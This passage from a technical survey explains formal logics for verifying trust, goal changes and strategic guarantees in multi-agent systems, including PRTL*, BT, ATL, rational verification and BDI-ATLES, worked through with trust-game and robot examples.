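| Investor | he believes with probability above 0.7 that Alice is active | he does not believe this |
| Opportunist | never satisfied | always satisfied |

Every guard has a value between 0 and 1. For a condition that is simply true or false, the value is 1 or 0. The probability that the agent takes up an intention is then

value of its guard ÷ sum of the values of the guards on all legal intentions

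At the start, Bob gives a probability of 2/3 to Alice being active, which is below the 0.7 threshold for sharing. Her investment raises this probability to 6/7, or about 0.86. If Bob is an investor, the guard on sharing then has the value 1 and the guard on keeping has the value 0, so he shares with probability 1 / (1 + 0) = 1. If the threshold were 0.9, he would keep the money even as an investor, because Alice has no other way to show in a single round that she is active.

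A guard's value can also be an agent's degree of belief. For example, the guard on sharing could be Bob's probability that Alice is active, and the guard on keeping could be his probability that she is passive. These values are 6/7 and 1/7, so he shares with probability 6/7. Both intentions are now possible, so a guarantee covering all of Bob's possible intentions has to allow for him keeping the money. Huang and colleagues prefer guards that leave only one possible intention, partly because they think this is closer to how people decide.

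The formula for the probabilities divides by zero if every guard has the value 0. An engineer who writes guards for B must therefore make sure that some guard is satisfied in every situation, including unexpected ones. Bob's guards meet this requirement because the guard on keeping is satisfied exactly when the guard on sharing is not.

An engineer could express some of the commitment rules in the previous section as guards, but would have to reverse them, because a guard applies to the intention an agent adopts, not the one it drops. To make B blindly committed to a delivery, for example, the engineer would guard every other intention with the condition that B believes the dose has arrived. Single-minded commitment is harder to express, because it depends on whether B believes delivery is still possible. Guards cannot contain temporal operators, so the engineer would have to add a label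 such as "the road is open" to the states and refer to that label in the guard instead.

Guards also let one agent's decisions depend on another's. Huang and Kwiatkowska give Alice a guard that lets her invest only if her trust in Bob's willingness to share is at least 0.7. If Bob has shared with her before, she is inclined to invest again. This explains, without changing the payoffs, why real people might invest.

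In this model, changes of belief lead to changes of goal and intention, and never the other way round. This suits an agent that deliberates, but B's goals can also change independently of its beliefs, because a technician installs new software or a fault corrupts its memory. An engineer can include such a change by adding a label for it, such as "new software installed", and referring to that label in the guards, but only if the engineer has thought of the change.

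### Three operators for changes of mind

Huang and colleagues add three operators to the logic of probability and branching time. They write them as double-struck letters with an agent's name attached. For any formula φ and any history of the game so far:

- 𝔾_Bob φ is true if, for every set of goals that is possible for Bob now, φ holds immediately after he switches to it.
- 𝕀_Bob φ is true if, for every intention that is possible for Bob now, φ holds immediately after he switches to it.
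- ℂ_Bob φ is true if there is at least one intention that is legal for Bob now such that φ holds immediately after he switches to it.

These are the goal, intention and capability operators. 𝔾_Bob φ means that φ is true whichever goals Bob now adopts. It does not mean that φ is one of Bob's goals, as GOAL(φ) would in Rao and Georgeff's logic. 𝔾 is also unrelated to the G that stands for "always".

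The formula 𝔾_Alice P≤0.9 [F invest] means that, whatever goal Alice takes up, she invests with probability at most 0.9. It is true at the start of the game, because the probability is 0.3 if she is passive and 0.9 if she is active. The formula ℂ_Bob P≤0 [X keep] means that Bob has a legal intention under which he will certainly not keep the money in his next action. After Alice has invested, this is true even if Bob is an opportunist, because he could legally intend to share.

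The goal operator 𝔾 does not account for how likely a change is. If Bob has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming an opportunist, 𝔾 gives that change as much weight as one with a probability of one half. The operator also covers only possible goals, and the logic has no matching operator for goals that are merely legal. An engineer who knows nothing about Bob's motives can work around this by making all of Bob's guards trivial (always true). Every legal change then becomes possible, so 𝔾_Bob covers them all.

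### One promise under different changes of mind

Suppose an active Alice has invested, and Bob is an investor who intends to share but has not yet acted. Alice wants to know whether he will share in his next action, written as P≥1 [X share]. Huang and colleagues do not specify the probabilities of Bob's goals in this example. Assume that Bob can still change both his goal and his intention, and that he has a positive probability of becoming an opportunist.

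| Formula | What Bob may change first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| P≥1 [X share] | nothing | true |
| 𝕀_Bob P≥1 [X share] | his intention | true |
| 𝔾_Bob P≥1 [X share] | his goal | true |
| 𝔾_Bob 𝕀_Bob P≥1 [X share] | his goal, then his intention | false |
| ℂ_Bob P≥1 [X keep] | his intention, to any legal one | true |

Alice has her guarantee when Bob's goal is fixed. As long as he remains an investor who has seen her invest, sharing is the only intention he can have, even if he reconsiders.

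The third formula extends the guarantee to all of Bob's possible goals, but not in any useful sense, because a goal change leaves everything else in the state as it was. If Bob becomes an opportunist, he still has an investor's intention to share, so he shares. The fourth formula also lets Bob's intention change to match his new goal. An opportunist's only possible intention is to keep the money, so the guarantee fails.

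Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this separation can be counter-intuitive. They recommend modelling a simultaneous change of goal and intention as two transitions, first the goal and then the intention. The order matters, because 𝕀_Bob 𝔾_Bob P≥1 [X share] is true. Here Bob settles his intention while he is still an investor and changes his goal only afterwards. Anyone given a guarantee about an agent "whatever its goals" should therefore check that the agent's intention could change after its goals did.

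The last formula in the table is consistent with the second because Bob could legally keep the money, but as an investor he would not. The formula 𝔾_Bob ℂ_Bob P≥1 [X share] is also true, since Bob is able to share under any goal. So Alice can be certain that Bob is able to share, but not that he is willing to. Huang and colleagues' trust operators measure ability and willingness separately.

### What happens after the change

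The most important limit on these guarantees, mentioned briefly in the 2019 paper, is that the temporal and probability operators taken from older logics, such as "next", "always" and P≥q, cover only futures in which all agents keep their current mental states. In terms of the copies described above, these futures stay within one copy.

In a repeated trust game, the formula 𝔾_Bob 𝕀_Bob P≥1 [G ¬keep] would therefore allow Bob to change his goal and intention now, but never again in the endless future that follows. Putting "always" in front of the formula allows the change to come at any time, but there is still only one change of goal, followed by one change of intention. Under the plain encoding, "always" covers every sequence of changes, because each change is an ordinary step in the run.

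The numbers in this example are not from Huang and colleagues. Suppose Alice invests in every round, and before each round there is a 1% chance, independent of earlier rounds, that Bob turns opportunist and keeps the money. If his mental state is fixed at the start, the probability that he shares in all of the first 100 rounds is 1. If it can change only before the first round, the probability is 0.99. The true probability, with a possible change before every round, is 0.99^100, or about 37%. After 500 rounds it is below 1%, and the probability that Bob never keeps the money is zero. Yet P≥1 [G ¬keep] is true at the start, because the logic evaluates it as if Bob will go on intending to share.

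An engineer could cover 100 rounds by nesting the operators 100 times, so that Bob may change his goal and intention before each action. Huang and colleagues designed the operators to be chained this way. But the nested formula would be false from the first round, because the goal operator treats a 1% chance of defection like any other possible change. Alice would learn from it only that Bob might defect, which she already knew, and not that he has a 37% chance of going 100 rounds without defecting.

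The plain encoding works better for this question. A variable that records whether Bob has turned opportunist needs only two values, and a probabilistic model checker could compute the 37% directly. This works only because the chance of defection is the same in every round. If Bob's guards depend on his beliefs, the variable has to record those too. Suppose Alice's goal never changes, and Bob's odds that she is active triple each time she invests and fall to a seventh each time she withholds. These odds can take infinitely many values as the game goes on, so no variable with finitely many values can record them all exactly. Huang and colleagues' model can describe such a Bob, but because it lets beliefs depend on an unlimited history, checking formulas of their full logic is undecidable.

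## Computing trust in an agent whose intentions are hidden

Alice cannot see whether Bob is an investor or an opportunist, or whether he intends to share. She can still work out a degree of trust, meaning how far to rely on him, from what she has seen and what she assumes about him. The ideas about which factors should determine it come from a psychological theory.

### What trust consists of

Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone, of Italy's National Research Council, outlined the theory in 1998 in *Principles of trust for MAS* (MAS stands for multi-agent systems). In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) list seven beliefs on which trust rests. Trust in their sense always concerns a particular goal, so A may trust B to carry a dose but not to mix one. For the hospital delivery, A's beliefs would be:

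- competence: B is able to deliver the dose
- disposition: B will actually deliver it
- dependence: A needs B for the delivery, or is at least better off relying on B
- fulfilment: the dose will reach the ward, thanks to B
- willingness: B has decided to deliver the dose and intends to
- persistence: B's intentions are stable enough that it will not change its mind on the way
- self-confidence: B knows that it can deliver the dose

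Willingness and persistence spell out what disposition means for a trustee with intentions of its own. Castelfranchi and Falcone then compute a degree of trust by multiplying how strongly A believes in each of four things:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence

Opportunity covers outside circumstances, such as a clear corridor. Suppose A is sure that B intends to deliver and will persist, but is 0.9 confident that the corridor is clear and 0.8 confident that B's gripper will hold. The degree of trust is 0.72. A would have the same degree of trust in another robot with a perfect gripper and a clear corridor if A were 0.9 confident that it intends to deliver and 0.8 confident that it will persist.

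The economist Oliver Williamson argued that the word "trust" adds nothing to talk of probability and risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that he would be right if trust were only a probability, but they think the beliefs behind the probability also matter, partly because they determine what to do when it is low. The hospital should repair one robot's gripper, whereas the other robot may need a larger battery or fewer people who can give it orders. Castelfranchi and Falcone also imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a young man. The father would ask his son about the young man's character, not about the probability of an assault.

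They add that people may decide differently even when the overall probability is the same, for example by accepting a difficult task but not a doubtful partner. An artificial agent that decides once and cannot affect the outcome afterwards needs only the overall probability of 0.72 and the stakes. The separate beliefs become useful when A can intervene, or when B may change. For example, a single new order can end B's persistence, even if the gripper's failure rate this morning is still a fair guide to how it will do in the afternoon.

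The product also assumes that the four factors are independent, which is often false for a sensible robot. A single-minded B gives up when it learns that the only corridor is permanently blocked. If the corridor is open with probability 0.9, B persists exactly when it is open, and nothing else can make B fail, then B delivers with probability 0.9. The product gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because it counts the blockage twice.

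Some logicians have formalised the theory without probabilities. Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues did so because they think a single number loses important properties of trust. Castelfranchi, Falcone and Lorini, in *A non-reductionist Approach to Trust*, used a logic that ranks possibilities. Huang and colleagues wanted numbers that a computer could check, but their probabilistic rational temporal logic, PRTL*, still has separate operators for competence, disposition and dependence, and leaves out fulfilment.

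### From observations to beliefs

To compute a belief about Bob's mind, Alice needs some probabilities to start from. In PRTL* these come from preference functions, which give one agent's probabilities for how another agent's goals or intention will change in a given state. The name is misleading, since the function records what Alice expects of Bob and not what she would like him to do. It may give a positive probability only to legal changes. Huang and colleagues suggest deriving it from experience, personal preferences or social norms, and using equal probabilities when an agent has no information. In the trust game, they assume:

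| Who expects it | About what | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Bob | Alice's goal | active 2/3, passive 1/3 |
| Alice | Bob's goal | investor 1/2, opportunist 1/2 |
| Alice | Bob's intention if he is an investor | share 3/4, keep 1/4 |
| Alice | Bob's intention if he is an opportunist | share 0, keep 1 |

Alice's probabilities for Bob's goal must be the same whether she is active or passive, because Bob cannot see which she is.

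An agent in this model remembers everything it has observed and how many steps have passed. Suppose Bob is an investor and has just seen Alice invest. He computes his belief about her as follows:

1. He lists the histories that match his observations. There are two, one with an active Alice and one with a passive Alice.
2. He multiplies the probabilities along each history. An active Alice invests with probability 9/10, so that history gets 2/3 × 9/10 = 6/10. A passive Alice invests with probability 3/10, so the other gets 1/3 × 3/10 = 1/10.
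3. He divides each result by their sum, 7/10. His probability that Alice is active is now 6/7, which passes his 0.7 threshold for sharing, and his probability that she is passive is 1/7.

This is Bayes' rule. If Alice had withheld her money, the products would have been 2/30 and 7/30, and Bob's probability that she is active would have fallen to 2/9. The model gives the probabilities of actions, which are the same for both players. Each player's own preference function gives the probabilities of the other player's changes of mind, and each player treats their own changes as certain.

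Alice and Bob can assign different probabilities to the same event because their preference functions differ. Before anyone acts, an active Alice puts the chance that both of them end up with 20 dollars at 1/2 × 9/10 × 3/4 = 27/80, or about 34%. An investor Bob puts it at 70%, the probability that Alice invests, since he knows he will share if she does.

Huang and colleagues' paper has some slips in these figures. One example gives 1/2 as Bob's initial probability that Alice is passive, although the formula beside it gives 1/3. Another swaps the two initial probabilities and does not update them after she invests, which leaves Bob's probability that she is active at 1/3 instead of 6/7.

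### Able, willing and likely to share

Suppose an active Alice has invested and wants to know whether Bob will share next. PRTL* gives three numbers, each an average over the histories Alice cannot tell apart, weighted by how strongly she believes in each history.

- Plain belief averages the probability that Bob shares.
- Competence trust averages the probability that he would share under the best of his legal intentions.
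- Disposition trust averages the probability that he would share under the worst of his possible intentions.

In formulas, 𝔹_Alice, ℂ𝕋_Alice,Bob and 𝔻𝕋_Alice,Bob each take a threshold, as P does. For example, 𝔻𝕋≥0.5_Alice,Bob [X share] is true if Alice's disposition trust that Bob will share next is at least 0.5.

Investing tells Alice nothing new about Bob, so she still gives 1/2 to each of his possible goals.

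| If Bob is | Alice's belief | Chance of sharing, best legal intention | Chance of sharing, worst possible intention | Chance of sharing, as Alice expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| an investor | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| an opportunist | 1/2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | competence trust 1 | disposition trust 1/2 | plain belief 3/8 |

The plain belief is the one she has once Bob has settled his intention but has not yet acted. (In the paper's version of this calculation, the labels of two states are wrong, but the disposition trust still comes to 1/2.)

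Competence trust is 1 because sharing is legal for Bob whatever his goal. Disposition trust is 1/2 because only an investor would share. Plain belief is lower still because Alice expects an investor to share with probability 3/4, although Bob's guards make an investor certain to share. Huang and colleagues attribute this difference to her inaccurate prior knowledge of Bob.

If Alice could see Bob's goal and intention, she would not need to average over the possibilities. Competence trust would then reduce to the capability operator ℂ_Bob, and disposition trust to the intention operator 𝕀_Bob.

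Disposition trust depends on ability as well as willingness. A robot that always intends to deliver but drops one dose in ten gets 0.9 for both competence and disposition, because both operators use the probability of success. The gap between the two numbers is a better measure of what A may lose through B's unwillingness. It is zero for this robot and 1/2 for Bob.

Disposition trust is also very sensitive to small chances because its definition uses the worst case. If Bob's guards return degrees of belief instead, an investor keeps the money with probability 1/7. Disposition trust then drops to 0, although Bob will share with probability 1/2 × 6/7 = 3/7 by Alice's estimate of his goals. This is another reason why Huang and colleagues prefer guards that leave only one possible intention. The example also contradicts their remark that competence and disposition trust differ only if some legal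 intention is not possible. Both of an investor's legal intentions are possible here, yet the two kinds of trust differ as much as they can.

For thresholds of the form "at most", Huang and colleagues swap the best and worst cases. Alice's competence trust that Bob will share is therefore both at least 1 and at most 0. These bounds are consistent because Bob can either make sharing certain or rule it out.

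### Needing Bob, and counting on him to persist

PRTL*, like Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, distinguishes strong from weak dependence. Alice strongly depends on Bob for a result, at a given threshold, if exactly one of her plain belief and her competence trust meets that threshold. At a threshold of 0.9, she strongly depends on Bob to share because her competence trust (1) meets the threshold but her belief that he will share (3/8) does not.

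Huang and colleagues also want the definition of strong dependence to cover a trustee who could prevent a result that is otherwise expected, but it does not do so for "at least" thresholds. Competence trust is calculated for the trustee's best legal intention, so it cannot be lower than plain belief as long as the trustee may legally keep its current intention. If robot B is already carrying the dose and A is certain that the dose will arrive, competence trust and belief are both 1. The formula for strong dependence is then false, even though B could still go to the charger instead.

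Weak dependence compares what Alice can expect from Bob's likely intentions with the best she could achieve by changing her own intentions. Huang and colleagues suggest a version that uses payoffs instead of probabilities. Before investing, Alice could calculate that investing would return 20 dollars with probability 3/8, an average of 7.50 dollars, while withholding would guarantee her 10 dollars. Based on her own expectations, she should not rely on Bob. If she used the disposition trust of 1/2 instead of 3/8, she would expect 10 dollars either way.

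PRTL* has no operator for persistence, the belief in Castelfranchi and Falcone's list most directly related to changes of mind. Its trust operators allow one change of intention and then, like its temporal operators, hold every agent's mental state fixed. If B's delivery takes an hour, A's disposition trust therefore covers only the intention B starts with.

### Changing the priors

Each of these numbers is only as reliable as the probabilities used to compute it. If Alice assigns a probability of 4/5 instead of 1/2 to Bob being an investor, her disposition trust rises to 4/5 and her plain belief to 4/5 × 3/4 = 3/5. In a single round, disposition trust equals her prior that Bob is an investor, provided that he would share if he were one. If that prior is 1/2 only because she knows nothing about him, her disposition trust of 1/2 reflects ignorance rather than evidence.

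Bob's prior about Alice matters too, because his decision depends on it:

| Bob's prior that Alice is active | His belief after she invests | What an investor Bob does | Alice's disposition trust | Her plain belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 3/5 | keeps | 0 | 3/8 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | shares | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| 2/3 | 6/7 | shares | 1/2 | 3/8 |

An investment triples Bob's odds that Alice is active. He needs odds above 7 to 3 to pass his threshold, so his prior odds must be above 7 to 9, which is a prior probability above 7/16.

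Alice's plain belief is too high in the first row, because Bob is certain to keep the money, and too low in the other two, given how investors behave in the model. Her disposition trust is 1/2 in the second row and 0 in the first, even though her observations and assumptions are the same in both.

### Whose knowledge does disposition trust use?

Alice cannot compute these disposition values herself because they depend on which intentions are really possible for Bob, and she does not observe that. Huang and colleagues concede that this dependence is arguably unrealistic, and they limit the problem somewhat by using only the set of his possible intentions, not their probabilities.

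The paper discusses replacing that set with Alice's own preference function for Bob's intentions, including its probabilities. In the trust game, this gives 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 3/8, the same as her plain belief, because both calculations average the same outcomes with the same weights. Alice could compute this new version, but it would add nothing to her plain belief.

Huang and colleagues keep the original definition partly because agents also reason about each other's trust. If Bob's decision depends on how much Alice trusts him, the alternative definition would require him to have expectations about her expectations. The researchers wanted to avoid this complication early in the work.

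Mixing Bob's real intentions with Alice's guesses can give odd results. Suppose Bob keeps the money in the first round, and the two play a second round with the same goals. By Alice's estimates, an investor would have kept the money with probability 1/4 and an opportunist with probability 1, so her probability that Bob is an investor is now 1/8 ÷ (1/8 + 1/2) = 1/5. If she invests again, her disposition trust is 1/5, since an investor would now share. But an investor with Bob's guards would also have shared the first time, so Bob must be an opportunist, and the chance that he shares is zero.

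Better information about Bob removes the discrepancy. Huang and colleagues let Alice attach guards to her expectations of him. She multiplies her original probabilities by these guards, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If she knows Bob's rule and his prior about her, she can work out that an investor's guard is 1 for sharing and 0 for keeping. Her probability that an investor shares then rises from 3/4 to (3/4 × 1) ÷ (3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 0) = 1, and her plain belief rises from 3/8 to 1/2, which equals her disposition trust. Disposition trust is therefore most useful to an engineer who has the specifications of both agents, while an agent dealing with a stranger has only its plain belief.

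### Trust without mental states

Other researchers leave goals, intentions and probabilities out of the model. *Formalizing Group and Propagated Trust in Multi-Agent Systems* (Drawel, Bentahar and colleagues, 2020) presents a branching trust logic, BT, which extends the basic branching logic CTL with operators for trust. Each agent's local state has an entry for every other agent, reflecting their interaction so far. For A's trust in B, one state is linked to another if the second is reachable from the first and A's entry for B is the same in both. A trusts B to bring about a result if the result holds in every other state that the current state is linked to.

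In the four-state hospital model, suppose A's entry for B is "normal" in Waiting and Delivered, "busy" in Carrying and "suspect" in Diverted. The only other state linked to Waiting is Delivered, so at Waiting A trusts B to deliver, even though B can still divert the dose. If A could not notice the diversion and its entry in Diverted were also "normal", Diverted would be linked to Waiting too, and A would not trust B to deliver. So in this model A trusts B only because A would notice a diversion. Once the dose is on the ward, there are no other linked states, so by the definition A trusts B to bring about anything, even the impossible.

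BT also covers groups and chains of agents. If the clinic trusts the hospital about its trust in B to deliver, Drawel and colleagues infer that the clinic has propagated trust in B. But their definition of propagated trust applies to every chain of agents between the clinic and B, so the inference fails if another chain leads to a state without a delivery.

An earlier version of the logic, by Drawel and other colleagues, allowed trust only while the result did not yet hold, because it treated trust as complete once the trustee had done its job. This led to a paradox. If A trusted B to deliver the dose, the dose was on the ward in every linked state, so A no longer trusted B to deliver it in any of them. A therefore also trusted B to bring it about that A did not trust B to deliver it. BT drops the requirement that the result not yet hold.

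Because BT has no beliefs to update, its formulas can be translated into plain CTL:

1. For every pair of linked states, the translator adds a new state between them, with a transition into it and another out of it.
2. It labels the new state as artificial and records which agent's trust in which other agent the link represents.
3. It rewrites "A trusts B to deliver" as "in every next state that carries the label for A's trust in B, every next state has the dose on the ward".
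4. It restricts ordinary operators such as "next" and "until" to states without the artificial label.

A 2018 attempt at the translation left out such labels for the added steps, so some formulas that were false in the original model were true in the translated one. The corrected translation produces a model less than three times the size of the original, which an existing checker, NuSMV, can then check.

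Drawel and colleagues tested the approach on a protocol for orders between buyers and sellers. In one formula, they stated that the system can reach a point where every member of a group trusts that the seller can deliver the goods.

| Agents | States | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.01 s | 0.22 MB |
| 18 | 13,750 | 0.09 s | 39 MB |
| 33 | about 244 million | 0.41 s | 848 MB |
| 66 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 1,841 s | 2,378 MB |

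Checking more than two thousand trillion states in 31 minutes is impressive, but the number of states makes the task look harder than it was. It equals 5²², the number of states that 22 independent copies of the three-agent model would have. NuSMV represents sets of states compactly instead of listing each state, which works particularly well on repetitive models. Agents whose goals depend on their beliefs about one another would probably be much harder to check at that size.

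BT gains this speed by giving up the ability to represent a change of goal as such. If B gives up the delivery in the corridor, the model can record only what B does next and whether A's entry for B changes. A may stop trusting B, but no formula can distinguish a B that has become unwilling from one whose wheel has broken. An engineer could add B's goals to the states as labels, which would enlarge the model as usual, but trust would still be binary. Drawel and colleagues leave the effect of changes in agents' behaviour on group trust to future work on run-time verification.

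## Guarantees that hold whatever the other agents want

Every degree of trust in the trust game depended on what Alice assumed about Bob's mind. An agent can avoid such assumptions if it has a strategy that works whatever the other agent does. That guarantee covers every goal the other agent has or might adopt, because goals affect the outcome only through actions.

### Strategies that work against every behaviour

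Suppose robots A and B approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each has to cross once. At each step, a robot that has not yet crossed either enters or waits, and both choose at the same moment. Crossing takes one step. If both enter at once, they collide and neither ever gets across. As long as neither has crossed, their choices have these results:

| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
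| A enters | collision | A is across |
| A waits | B is across | nothing changes |

Once one robot is across, the other can enter safely whenever it likes.

Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, introduced a logic for games like this one. The logic, ATL for short, has formulas about coalitions, which are sets of one or more agents. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩ φ is true if the members of coalition C have strategies that make φ true however all the other agents behave. Two such formulas for the bridge, with robot A as a coalition of one, are

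⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬collision

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F A-across

The first is true because A can wait forever. The second is false because if A enters before B has crossed, B might enter at the same step, and if A waits for B, B might never cross.

A model checker can find this out with the marking procedure from the hospital example, changed so that it marks a state if A has a move that leads to a marked state whatever B does. It first marks the states in which A is across. Next it marks the state in which only B is across, because A can then enter. The starting state stays unmarked, since entering might cause a collision and waiting might change nothing. The running time is proportional to the number of transitions times the length of the formula.

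ATL contains the branching-time logic CTL as a special case. In CTL, "on some path" means that all the agents together can bring something about, so EF A-across is true at the start, but only because the robots could arrange it between them. Alur and colleagues give the example of a protocol that lets several processors share memory. Its CTL specification required that a processor can always eventually read and write, which would be true even if it needed the help of every other processor. The ATL version requires that the processor can get access whatever the others do.

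The formula ⟨⟨B⟩⟩ F delivered means that B can deliver a dose whatever the other agents do. Like competence trust, it concerns ability, and B may never choose to deliver. When A relies on B, A needs a formula with A inside the brackets and B outside. The guarantee then holds as long as A follows its plan, even if B changes its goals at every step.

Leaving out the goals also keeps the model small. In an earlier example, including the possible goals of three robots increased the number of states from 1,000 to 4,096,000. Checking an ATL guarantee against everything the robots might do requires only the 1,000 physical states. If each robot has five moves, there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 combinations in each state, or 125,000 transitions in total.

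The guarantee depends on the list of moves. If a technician fits B with a tool that opens locked boxes, a proof about the old B no longer applies. *I Would If I Could* (2026) deals with such cases by adding updates to a logic of this family. An update can change which strategies a coalition has, so the checker has to work out the update's effects before evaluating any formula within its scope.

### Getting across as well

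Waiting forever is safe but useless. ATL allows only one temporal operator after each coalition, whereas its extension ATL* allows any linear-time formula there, including conditional promises:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩ (G ¬collision ∧ (F B-across → F A-across))

Robot A can guarantee that it never collides with robot B and that, if B ever gets across the bridge, A does too. It can do this by waiting until B is across before entering. If B follows the same strategy, both robots wait at the bridge forever.

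A can do much better by using chance, which ATL leaves out. Suppose A secretly picks one of the next 100 steps at random. It enters at that step, unless B crosses earlier, in which case A follows straight after. The robots collide only if B enters at the step A picked, so A gets across within 100 steps with probability at least 0.99, even if B's only goal is to ram it. With a deadline of n steps, the highest probability A can guarantee is (n − 1)/n, so it can never be certain of crossing safely.

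All this assumes that B cannot see A's move before making its own. Alur and colleagues distinguish an environment that chooses independently from a more powerful one that can react within the same step. If B can react that fast, it can enter whenever A does and keep A from ever getting across.

### Assuming that the others are rational

Requiring a guarantee against every possible behaviour of the other agents is often too strict. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (2026) gives the example of a car on a road where all the other drivers are conspiring to kill its passenger. The best strategy in that case is to keep the car locked in a garage.

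Rational verification assumes instead that each agent pursues a known goal. Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis*, argue that whether a property holds on runs that require an agent to act irrationally is irrelevant. They check properties on the runs that can result from a Nash equilibrium, where no agent gains by deviating alone. In their models, each agent's goal is a linear-time formula, and its only preference is for runs that satisfy the goal over runs that don't. Each agent's strategy is pure, meaning it involves no chance.

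For the bridge, the equilibria depend on the goals as follows:

| A wants | B wants | In every equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| to cross safely | to cross safely | both cross, one after the other |
| to cross safely | only to enter at the first step | B crosses first and A follows |
| only to enter at the first step | only to enter at the first step | they collide |
| to cross safely | only to cause a collision | B crosses first and A follows |

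The first row is safe because, in every equilibrium, A crosses and the two robots never enter at the same step. If they entered together, A would do better to wait one step, let B cross and then follow. If A never crossed, it would do better to follow B or, if B never entered, to go at once.

*On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) turns this reasoning into a general test for a class of goals that includes crossing safely. The checker looks for a run on which, if any agent that misses its goal had acted differently at any step, the others could have kept it from its goal from then on. A run that passes can come from an equilibrium, because the others can threaten to punish any deviation. The collision fails the test because if A had waited, nothing could have stopped it from crossing.

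In the last row of the table, B wants to ram A, yet in every equilibrium it drives across and lets A follow. This happens because A's equilibrium strategy is a best reply to the one B actually uses, as if A knew in advance what B would do. For any pure strategy of B's, A has a reply that gets it across, so A crosses in every equilibrium, whatever B wants. In ATL, A must choose its strategy first, and that strategy must work against everything B might do, so only the ATL guarantee protects A from a hostile robot whose plans it cannot foresee.

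The second row is listed as safe for the same reason, on the assumption that A has adjusted to B's new goal. Suppose both robots want to cross safely and have settled that A goes first. If B's goal then changes to entering at the first step and A doesn't find out, both enter and collide.

Safety can fail even if the agents' goals don't change. The first row covers an equilibrium in which A goes first and another in which B goes first. If each robot follows the equilibrium that favours it, they collide, although every equilibrium is safe. They need a traffic light or a rule of the road so that both follow the same equilibrium. (A later section covers further ways to coordinate for programs that can read each other's code.) A Nash equilibrium also rules out only gains that one agent can make alone. Two agents might still gain by changing their strategies together, and Gutierrez and colleagues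 mention strong Nash equilibrium as one of the stricter alternatives.

### Limiting agents to their plans

BDI-ATLES, the logic by Yadav and Sardina whose formulas list agents' plans and starting goals, lies between these two approaches. A listed agent may choose any of its plans that serves one of its goals in the current situation, even if the choice is a poor one. Unlisted agents can do anything physically possible.

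A plan in this logic consists of a condition, an action and a goal. Suppose B's only plan is "if A is across, enter, in order to get across". B then stands still until A has crossed. A can enter at the first step and be sure of crossing safely, which neither ATL formula could guarantee when B was unrestricted.

Yadav and Sardina state that a coalition's guarantee can fail if an agent outside it gains goals or plans, but not if that agent loses some. An engineer unsure how B's goals will change could therefore check the guarantee once, against every goal B might adopt. If it holds, it would also hold for any subset of those goals.

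This rule needs a qualification because, in the checking algorithm, an agent with no applicable plan stands still. Suppose B has the goal of crossing and a plan to enter at once. If A waits, B is certain to cross. If B no longer has that goal, it never moves, so the guarantee fails. This matters when someone relies on another agent to act, such as to make a delivery. The engineer can restore the rule by giving B, for each goal, an extra plan that lets it stand still. The check with the full list then covers the case where B stays idle.

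The checking algorithm takes time exponential in the number of agents and goals because it tracks achieved goals. Yadav and Sardina also offer a version for maintenance goals, which become active again whenever something violates them. Their example is a Mars robot that refuels when its fuel drops below a threshold. This version runs in polynomial time. It also suits an agent that changes its mind, because the physical state alone determines which of the listed goals are active. If the list is complete and includes the plans for standing still, then B's moves are always among those the check allowed, even if B drops a goal and resumes it later.

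Longer lists give weaker guarantees, and if B has a plan for every possible move, the result is no better than ATL. The logic also assumes that every agent sees the whole state and that each plan is a single action.

### Expressive power and cost

Strategy logic can express all the guarantees above that do not involve chance or plan lists. It has variables for strategies, and its formulas can combine "there is a strategy" and "for every strategy" in any order. *Formal Verification of Debates in Argumentation Theory* (2019) describes ATL as the fragment in which formulas express that the coalition has strategies that work against all strategies of the other agents. A strategy logic formula can also refer to the same strategy more than once. This is needed to define an equilibrium, because the definition compares A's strategy with every alternative while B's stays the same.

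The costs below apply when every agent sees the whole state:

| Method | What it can state | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL | what a coalition can force, one temporal operator at a time | proportional to transitions × formula length |
| BDI-ATLES | the same, with some agents limited to plans for listed goals | exponential in agents and goals |
| ATL* | that a coalition can force any linear-time formula | doubly exponential |
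| Strategy logic | statements about named strategies, including equilibria | no fixed number of stacked exponentials is enough |
| Equilibrium checking, linear-time goals | what holds in some or every equilibrium | doubly exponential |
| Equilibrium checking, GR(1) goals and specification | whether some equilibrium satisfies the specification | polynomial for a fixed number of agents |
| Equilibrium checking, average-reward goals and GR(1) specification | the same, for agents that maximise a long-run average | NP-complete |

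Doubly exponential growth is so steep that 2^(2^n) rises from about 4 billion at a size of n = 5 to about 18 billion billion at n = 6. *Reasoning About Strategies* (2011) describes this growth as a consequence of ATL*'s greater expressiveness. The running time depends mostly on the formula. Alur and colleagues show that for any fixed ATL* formula the time is polynomial in the size of the model, so short formulas may still be practical.

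GR(1), the fragment that Gutierrez and colleagues use to reduce the complexity of equilibrium checking, contains formulas of the form "if certain things happen infinitely often, then certain other things do too". The goal of crossing the bridge can be written this way. A robot that is across stays across, so "A eventually gets across" is equivalent to "A is across infinitely often". Collisions are also permanent, so "there is never a collision" fits too. For two robots, the engineer can therefore check for safe equilibria in polynomial time.

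### When agents cannot see everything

An agent has imperfect information if it sees only part of the state, and perfect recall if it remembers everything it has seen. Alur and colleagues state that checking ATL is undecidable for a coalition whose members have both, relying on an unpublished result by Mihalis Yannakakis. *Model-checking ATL under Imperfect Information and Perfect Recall Semantics is Undecidable* (Dima and Ţiplea, 2011) gave the first published proof.

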